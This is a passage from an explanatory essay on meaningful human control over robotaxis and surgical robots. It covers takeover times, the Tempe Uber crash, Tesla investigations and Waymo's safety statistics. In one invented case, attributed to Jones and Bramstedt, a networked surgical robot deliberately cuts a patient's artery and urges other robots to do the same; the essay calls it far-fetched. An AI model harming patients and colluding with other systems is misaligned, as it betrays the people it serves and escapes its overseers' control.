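Waymo's main technical remedy was to make the cars less dependent on people by sending them information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The trouble in San Francisco suggests that more human involvement does not always mean more control, because the cars caused some of it by waiting for a human to confirm a decision that they could usually make correctly. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

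### Control without a hand on the wheel

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) reject the idea that a machine is under control only if someone is operating it. They began with autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments were demanding "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without controlling it in a morally meaningful way.

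Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. A severe phobia fails the first requirement because it can keep someone indoors even when they know they should go out and help. Brainwashing fails the second because the resulting decisions are not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions for machines.

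They call one condition tracking. The machine must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Even if it has behaved well so far, it must also be a machine that would have behaved differently if the relevant facts had been different. They illustrate this with a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

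The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the machine be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for it, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do, nobody meets the condition. This would leave a gap in responsibility, a problem that surgeons and lawyers also raise about robots.

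On this account, Dietterich's first premise is false, because a machine that acts without supervision can be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and its behaviour can be traced back to someone who understands the machine.

#### A robotaxi

For a car, the relevant reasons are mainly the public's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but need not follow one driver's peculiar reading of them. A passenger's wish to hurry therefore does not override a school bus's stop sign. The Waymos that drove past stopped school buses in 2025 failed to track an important reason, even though they hit nobody.

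A subtler case occurred in November 2026, when a Waymo tried to pass a police road block. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes how Californian patrol cars slow a motorway by zigzagging across all the lanes with their lights on. When he first met one of these road blocks, he did not know what it was, but he guessed that the police did not want anyone to pass. The Waymo might well have avoided hitting anything, but the police may hold traffic back so that someone can clear debris from a road they believe is empty.

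Neither failure proves that robotaxis are out of control in general, because the account requires tracking only in "a sufficient number of occasions" and does not specify how many. Companies can also improve tracking by changing a car's surroundings instead of its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and keeping Waymos off motorways works the same way.

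The tracing condition is easier to satisfy on paper. Waymo's engineers know the software, and its managers know that the public will blame the company. A remote worker who answers one question and moves on to another car is a poor candidate because they see only a moment of the trip. For the power cut, tracing leads to whoever decided how many staff would handle the confirmation requests as the fleet grew. Someone at Waymo could have calculated in advance how many were needed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such people to be able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as open to blame.

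#### A robot that removes a gallbladder

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which connects it to the main bile duct. The classic serious mistake is to confuse the two ducts and cut the main bile duct instead. A robot that identified the cystic duct mostly by its usual position would succeed in most patients, for the same reason that the wolf program usually succeeded, but it would fail in a patient whose ducts lay differently. A robot that tracked the surgeon's reasons would detect that the anatomy was unclear and hold off cutting.

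Tracing could fail here in the same way as with the weapon. The manufacturer's engineers might know that unusual anatomy causes the robot to make mistakes but expect surgeons to choose suitable patients. The surgeon might accept responsibility for the patient but believe that the robot can handle any gallbladder. To meet the condition, the surgeon would need to know which patients the robot is likely to make mistakes on, which requires training and published results in addition to a signed form.

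The account has a weakness that matters for Dietterich's argument. Tracking comes close to requiring that the machine work well, so whether it is under control partly becomes a question of whether it is reliable. Someone who fears losing control may want protection if the machine turns out to be unreliable. Tracing gives some protection by requiring that there be people who understand the machine, but it does not require that any of them be able to intervene in time.

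### Machines that already act alone

Dietterich's second premise is most disputable if it forbids machines to act without direct control or supervision, because doctors already implant defibrillators that do so. The device sits under the skin of the chest, monitors the heart through a wire, and delivers a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. It must act before a doctor can respond, because a person whose heart stops pumping loses consciousness within seconds and can die within minutes.

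A 2002 trial by Arthur Moss and colleagues followed 1,232 people whose hearts had been damaged by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with an implanted defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one. About one in nine patients with a defibrillator received at least one unnecessary shock, which is painful and frightening, but few people would conclude that doctors should never have implanted the devices.

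Dietterich would probably agree. In 2014 he told GiveWell that automated decisions are ideal for problems that need a quick solution and that machines solve better than people. A defibrillator fits that description well. He said autonomy has less benefit for slower decisions.

Doctors still have some control over a defibrillator, even though nobody supervises each shock. They set the heart rate at which it acts, check its records at follow-up visits and can usually suspend the shocks by placing a magnet over it. In 2012 Moss and colleagues found that setting the device to start treatment at 200 beats a minute instead of 170 greatly reduced needless treatment and roughly halved deaths.

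The laser that reshapes the cornea acts alone for much shorter periods. A tracker measures the eye's position hundreds of times a second and moves the beam to follow it. A surgeon needs about a fifth of a second to react to a movement, and in that time a laser firing 500 pulses a second would put 100 of them in the wrong place. The surgeon can stop the treatment by lifting a foot off a pedal, but cannot react fast enough to make the tracker's corrections.

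These devices are exceptions to the second premise, but the worry behind it is still justified. A defibrillator takes one kind of measurement and has a few possible responses. A robotaxi has to deal with everything that can happen in a street, and a robot removing a gallbladder would make many decisions, each affecting the next. It's reasonable to demand more human control when a machine can make more kinds of mistakes and when those mistakes are harder to undo.

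Some Minneapolis politicians proposed in September 2026 to require a licensed driver in every robotaxi, according to Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*. Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban. Its supporters mainly want to protect drivers' jobs, though they also cite public safety. The rule would restore human supervision, at least formally, so the city's robotaxis could stay on the road but would no longer be fully autonomous.

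### Should a surgeon always be able to override the robot?

In *The Bot is Up!* (2026), the paediatric surgeon Jones and the bioethicist Bramstedt reach a conclusion close to Dietterich's, but they argue from the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act in advance to prevent harm. They propose a framework called HOT-Bot, for "humane", "oversight" and "transparency". "Humane" covers safety, fairness, privacy and a real benefit to the patient. Transparency means telling surgeons and patients what the AI does and what its limits are. Oversight means that the surgeon can control, override or stop the robot at any time and remains accountable for the operation.

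Jones and Bramstedt oppose fully autonomous surgery "for now", so they can change their minds if robots improve, unlike someone who accepts Dietterich's definition.

They support the framework with two invented cases. In one, a robot working with little human input misses a treatable cancer beside the surgical site while the surgeon is not involved. Doctors find the cancer six months later, when it is much larger. The power to override the robot would not have been enough to help this patient, because someone would first have had to be watching and spot the cancer.

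In the other case, a robot connected to the internet deliberately cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair and encourages other robots to do the same, endangering more than 50,000 patients. A robot with such motives is far-fetched, but a faulty software update or a cyberattack could also make many robots fail together. It would then help to have a surgeon at each table who could stop the robot, provided the stop control did not depend on the software that failed.

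The main difficulty is speed. Suppose a robot is moving a needle at 50 millimetres a second when the tissue shifts. In the fifth of a second that an alert surgeon needs to react, the needle travels a centimetre, which could be far enough to reach a bile duct. A rule requiring the robot to wait for permission before correcting itself could therefore injure the patient it was meant to protect. Jones and Bramstedt do not say how fast an override must work, and they describe their framework as ethical guidance, not engineering solutions.

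Engineers can meet part of this objection by dividing control by timescale. The robot makes corrections that take milliseconds, and the surgeon decides whether to pause, change the plan or take over. Eye lasers already work this way. This division is compatible with HOT-Bot if "override" means stopping the robot or taking over from it, but not if it means approving every correction.

It is unclear who should prevail when the surgeon and the machine disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe aircraft collision-avoidance systems that pilots follow by default in split-second emergencies but can override. Overriding them can be deadly. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. But a machine that nobody can overrule is dangerous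 when its information is wrong. If a robot's map of the body is off by a centimetre, its software may stop the surgeon from reaching a bleeding vessel.

The case for keeping a human override is stronger in surgery than on the road, because the surgeon may be the only safe fallback. To take over, the surgeon needs instruments ready to use, a clear view and an accurate idea of what the robot has just done, as well as a stop button.

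## Whether a human supervisor makes the machine safer

Dietterich proposes designing a human and a machine as one system instead of making the machine fully autonomous. This assumes that adding a person reduces harm, which depends on what the person has to do. A driver who is steering or a surgeon who is moving an instrument is already busy with the task, while someone who only watches may have nothing to do for hours and then have a few seconds to prevent an accident.

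### A jumbo jet over the Pacific

Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated the handover problem with China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. At 41,000 feet the outer engine on the right wing lost power, and the plane began to pull to the right. The autopilot could not move the rudder, which pilots normally use to correct this, so it used other control surfaces to keep the wings level and had to move them further and further. The plane was also slowing, and the captain was concentrating on its speed. When he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose, the plane rolled to the right and dived. It fell about 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes before the crew regained control. They landed in San Francisco with two people seriously injured.

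American investigators blamed the captain for failing to monitor his instruments and relying too much on the autopilot. But the autopilot had also hidden the problem from him by compensating for it, and he took over just as the plane was about to go out of control.

Two years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of failure in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault until it is too late to correct, and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

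### The better the machine, the less prepared the person

Bainbridge, who wrote mostly about industrial plants, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, including rescuing the system when it fails. The operator is badly placed to rescue it. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent months watching a machine may overcorrect when they take over. They also lack an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process.

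Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge notes the irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

Later research partly supports her view that skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without the computer, deciding what to do next and recognising failures.

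Bainbridge thought a machine should shut a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If someone has to keep the process stable, as with a plane in the air, a well-practised person may cope with a failure that unfolds over minutes. For failures within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. A robotaxi can usually shut down by parking, but an operation is more like a flight because someone has to keep the patient stable.

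### How quickly drivers take over

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and may play a game on a tablet while the car drives itself. An alarm warns of an obstacle in the lane, and researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 takeover studies. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower with a device in their hands, and faster if the danger was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. A 2022 meta-analysis by Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia found that non-driving tasks and short warnings also tend to make people drive worse after taking over.

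Individual experiments help explain the wide range. Christian Gold and colleagues gave 32 drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds acted sooner, after about 2.1 seconds rather than 3.1, but generally made worse decisions. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency. When they had no other task, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about another 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily.

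A car that allows only the average time will therefore leave many drivers too little time to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, normally requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. That is enough for most people in these experiments, and the automatic stop protects those who are slower.

The driver of a Level 2 car often gets no alarm and has to notice the car's mistake. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this on a track with 76 people, who supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Twenty-one people, or 28%, crashed even though they were looking at the object and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. A camera that checks a driver's eyes would not have helped them, because they saw the object but expected the car to avoid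 it.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
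|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other" and did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
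| 0.2 | An alarm sounded as the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The supervisor began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its staff occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

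Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If the braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision after that second, the car would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the supervisor to intervene, but the car did not alert her when the second began.

The Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were also switched off whenever the company's own self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

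The supervisor was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but also called such distraction a typical effect of automation and criticised Uber for failing to prevent it. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras facing its drivers.

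A human supervisor could therefore have saved Herzberg's life, but Uber had made the car less safe by relying on one instead of automatic braking, when it could have had both. Before resuming tests that December, it changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. It also put two people in each car again and installed a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

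### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Uber trained and paid its supervisor, but Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its cars. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes that initially appeared to involve Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something in its path, and 14 people died.

In 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could tell how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators knew how the driver had responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

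NHTSA put part of the blame on the design of Tesla's Autopilot. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering, while other companies' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. The review does not show how often supervision works, because when a driver intervenes in time, there is no crash to investigate.

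In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls. It had updated almost 99% of them by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But crashes continued after the recall, and in April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy worked, as reported in Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*.

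NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD). One investigation, begun in October 2024, concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla thought a later update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it seeks a recall.

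In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence. According to *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the drivers may not have known that FSD was struggling or that they had to intervene. Dietterich and Horvitz had hoped that AI would predict when it needed a person's help, but a system cannot do this if it does not detect when its view is impaired.

Another investigation began in October 2025, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, and many drivers in accidents said the car had given no warning, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. NHTSA has closed a less serious case about a feature that lets owners move a car by phone. The feature had caused about 100 low-speed crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature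 After Software Updates* (2026).

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further deaths in federal records.

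A human supervisor can also make mistakes. A Tesla driver in Texas overrode the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Tesla argues that supervised driving is safer overall. Its October 2026 figures, reported in *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), show one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 2.0 million for Teslas driven by hand with their safety features on. No independent body has audited these figures, and drivers may use FSD more on easier roads. The figures also measure the driver and machine together, so we cannot tell from them how many crashes the driver prevented. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, studied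 partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes.

### Surgeons who watch a robot

Researchers have run far fewer takeover experiments with surgeons than with drivers. Some of the best evidence that surgeons can take over comes from bone surgery. In 2003 Matthias Honl and colleagues compared hip replacements done by hand with ones in which a robot milled the thigh bone. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the surgeons had to abandon the robot and finish by hand. They could do this because bone stays still while a surgeon picks up another tool. The study did not measure how quickly the surgeons reacted to an error.

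Taking over is harder in soft tissue. On a da Vinci robot, for example, the instrument won't follow the surgeon's hand until the surgeon's grip matches the instrument's position. If a surgeon needed 2.7 seconds to take over, the average for drivers, a needle moving at just 5 millimetres a second would travel 13.5 millimetres before the surgeon stopped it. To limit that to one millimetre, the robot would have to move at less than 0.4 millimetres a second, which is too slow for most surgery. The comparison is rough because surgeons may react faster than drivers.

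Attention is a problem even for surgeons who keep their hands on the instruments. In 2013 Benjamin Dixon and colleagues asked 32 surgeons to find targets inside a cadaver's nose. The 15 surgeons whose display overlaid computer guidance on the camera image hit the targets more accurately, but only one of them noticed a foreign object in plain view, compared with seven of the 17 without the overlay.

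Skills can fade quickly. In 2012 Erika Jenison and colleagues found that newly trained surgeons had lost a significant part of their skill with a surgical robot after four weeks without practice. Experienced surgeons probably keep theirs for longer. Evidence from real patients comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 examinations that experienced Polish specialists did without AI. The share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell within months, from 28.4% before their clinics introduced the software to 22.4% afterwards. The patients or workloads may also have changed between the two periods, and searching for growths is a different skill from surgery.

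Trainees could lose more than experienced surgeons, because they might never acquire the skills. Matthew Beane, who studied training at American hospitals, found in 2019 that most trainees in robotic surgery got little practice, since a senior surgeon can operate a da Vinci without much help. If robots also did the simple gallbladder removals alone, trainees would have few easy cases to learn on, and would then have to take over the hardest ones. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators work by hand for part of each shift. A hospital could do the same by reserving some operations for surgeons, but if the robot became better than the surgeons, those patients would get worse care so that the surgeons could stay in practice. Simulators would avoid this, though surgeons cannot use them to rehearse a complication that nobody has foreseen.

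### Skip the middle levels, or keep a person in direct control?

Some engineers conclude that companies should skip the levels of automation at which a person supervises the machine. Google reached this view after letting employees try a self-driving system on motorways around 2013. It had told them to watch the road, but its cameras recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that this was why the company had dropped the system and concentrated on cars that needed no driver.

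The evidence from the road supports Google's decision not to rely on ordinary drivers as supervisors. But trained supervisors do catch some of the car's mistakes, so removing the human doesn't necessarily make the car safer. In 2020 Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo reported on more than six million miles of automated driving, nearly all of it with a trained driver on board. The cars had 18 collisions or other contacts, most of them minor. Waymo's simulations indicated that there would have been 29 more if the drivers had not taken over.

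Companies must also test a car before removing the driver, so a company that skips the middle levels for its customers still needs supervisors for its test cars. The Tempe crash showed that test crews should be alert and closely monitored, and that the automatic brakes should stay on. Tesla now follows both routes, with FSD for its customers and Cybercabs for its robotaxi service.

Others conclude that a person should stay in direct control while the machine assists. On the road, the best evidence for this comes from automatic emergency braking, in which the human drives and the machine detects impending collisions. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino found that cars with this feature and a collision warning rear-ended other vehicles about half as often as cars without them. This arrangement leaves monitoring to the machine, which does not get bored, and keeps the driver in practice.

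Driverless cars and human driving with automated assistance both have better support than asking customers to watch a car that seldom fails. The choice between the two depends mainly on whether driverless cars crash less than people who drive with assistance, which is a harder standard to meet than crashing less than the average driver.

In surgery, the evidence favours direct control for soft-tissue operations. A surgeon at a da Vinci console is already controlling the instruments, so they can respond to a sudden bleed without first taking over from the machine. Engineers can still add machine assistance, such as software that keeps the instruments away from a nerve. Supervision suits bone milling and laser eye surgery better, because the surgeon can usually stop the machine without putting the patient in immediate danger.

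Skipping to full autonomy has much less support in soft-tissue surgery than in driving. The robot would have to control bleeding without help, and developers would have to test that ability on patients with a surgeon standing by. That surgeon would need to keep operating by hand on other patients to stay ready to take over.

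## How safe driverless cars have to be, and how safe they are

In 2017 Dietterich asked how many of a machine's mistakes society would tolerate, and he left the question open. For driverless cars, proposed answers range from no more than an average driver makes to a thousandth of that. Only Waymo has published enough data to test its cars against these standards.

### How much safer than a person?

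The lowest of the usual thresholds is the safety of the average human driver. A safer fleet will reduce crashes if it replaces a typical mix of drivers. But that mix includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and Streetsblog USA (2026), a transport news site, called the threshold far too low.

Britain has written a stricter threshold into law, requiring the car to be as safe as a careful and competent driver. Such a driver is sober, watches the road and slows down near a school. Someone who drives like that would take on extra risk by switching to a robotaxi that was only as safe as the average driver.

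Many people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a Chinese survey published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe. About half hoped for a risk a hundred times lower than that of current traffic. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan suggested one reason for such demands. The Americans they surveyed tended to think they drove more safely than most people, so a car of average safety seemed to them less safe than their own driving. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

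Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed the highest threshold in 2017. They estimated that human driving causes one death per million hours and assumed that society would want machines to cause no more than one per billion. They took this figure from airbags and from aviation, where it is the chance that a wing comes off in mid-air. Caches to Caches, a robotics blog, argues that people have accepted much less safety than this, and cites the spread of Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot is weak evidence, because a driver is still supposed to supervise it. Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week are better evidence, but only of what passengers accept, since cyclists and other road users do not choose whether to share the road with driverless cars.

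### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Deaths are the most important outcome and the hardest to measure, because they are rare per mile driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

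Call that rate F, so that F is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. If a driverless fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, its chance of getting through one mile without a death would be 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles would be

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn).

After a short distance this chance is close to 1, so a clean record proves nothing. Once it falls to 5%, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a clean record only one time in 20, and luck becomes a poor explanation. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for n gives

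n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A stricter threshold lowers the permitted death rate and lengthens the distance in proportion, so halving the rate doubles the distance. The second row of the table is for a careful driver, who is assumed to have half the average driver's death rate because there is no agreed figure for how much safer careful drivers are.

| Threshold | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
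|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Careful driver (assumed twice as safe) | 0.55 | 550 million |
| Four to five times as safe | 0.27 to 0.22 | 1.1 to 1.4 billion |
| A thousand times as safe | 0.001 | 275 billion |

The distances also depend on which year's rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would cut the first distance to about 224 million miles.

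All of these figures assume a perfect record. A large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, and it will then need more miles to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20% lower than the human rate would need about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the difference reliably. In their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, they concluded that companies "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and that regulations should be able to adapt as evidence arrives.

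Mobileye's researchers also saw that nobody could test a thousandfold gain in safety by driving. They instead proposed formal rules, such as rules on following distances, designed so that a car obeying them would never cause a crash. Engineers can check such rules mathematically, but the proof assumes that the car perceives the road correctly, so it would not hold if the car labelled a roll of carpet as tarmac.

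### Has Waymo driven far enough?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, just short of 275 million. At their recent pace, they should have passed 275 million in July and reached roughly 350 million by early December. That would be enough for the first row of the table if nobody had died.

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into vehicles stopped at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing driver struck and killed the motorcyclist, then drove off. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no other death in Waymo's federal crash reports between June 2025 and May 2026.

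Neither Waymo appears to have caused the fatal crash it was in, but both crashes should be counted because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who were hit by someone else. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average driver, a fleet needs to drive 435 million miles if it has had one death, and 578 million if it has had two.

RAND's human rate does not fit Waymo very well, however, because it counts people killed on all American roads, including motorways, while Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides figures for a closer comparison. In four areas where Waymo operates, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, not counting motorways. That is 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about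 six over the distance Waymo had driven by June.

If Waymo's cars had been in only two fatal crashes by then, that was fewer than would be expected of human drivers at that rate. But a fleet as deadly as those drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 95% standard. If there has been no fatal crash in the roughly 80 million miles since, that chance drops below 2%. One more fatal crash would raise it to about 5%.

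Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. Its record so far suggests, but does not quite prove, that its cars kill fewer people than average drivers do. The record cannot show that they are twice as safe.

### Building the human benchmark

Injuries give a much clearer answer because they are more common. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 68 non-fatal injury crashes for every fatal one. But it is hard to make the human figures comparable with the company's.

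Robotaxi companies must report minor collisions to NHTSA that most drivers would never report. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counted 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. Comparing the raw total with police statistics would therefore make the cars look far less safe than they are.

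Waymo's researchers therefore compare crashes by outcome, such as an injury or an inflated airbag. They build the human benchmark from state police records and estimates of the distance people drive, in four steps:

1. They keep only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out motorways.
2. They add injury crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so they divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.
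3. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile.
4. They count vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company's records contain only its own car's side of the crash, so the second figure is the right one to compare.

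The researchers do not adjust for unreported crashes that caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. If drivers fail to report some of those too, the comparison slightly understates Waymo's advantage on these measures.

### What Waymo's figures show

The first peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that over those miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than the human benchmarks.

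The results barely changed as the distance grew almost fivefold. Over 271.3 million miles, the cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of airbag crashes was also 82% lower. This table gives the number of injury crashes by type, with the human figures scaled to the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
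|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars do best where a driver has to judge a gap or notice someone crossing. They do least well in front-to-rear crashes, which now make up about half of their injury crashes. In many of these, another driver runs into the Waymo.

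The reduction is largest for crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small number, the true reduction is probably at least 85%. However, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can get a police report that confirms the injury, and otherwise lists the severity as unknown. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

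Once a human benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles, nearly all the statistical uncertainty in comparing it with Waymo comes from the number of Waymo crashes. Infobae's objection that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year therefore matters less than it seems.

### What insurers found

Using insurance claims avoids the problem of unreported crashes. Claims for damage or injury against a driver's insurer also give some indication of fault, whereas Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of who caused them. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against the company with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas.

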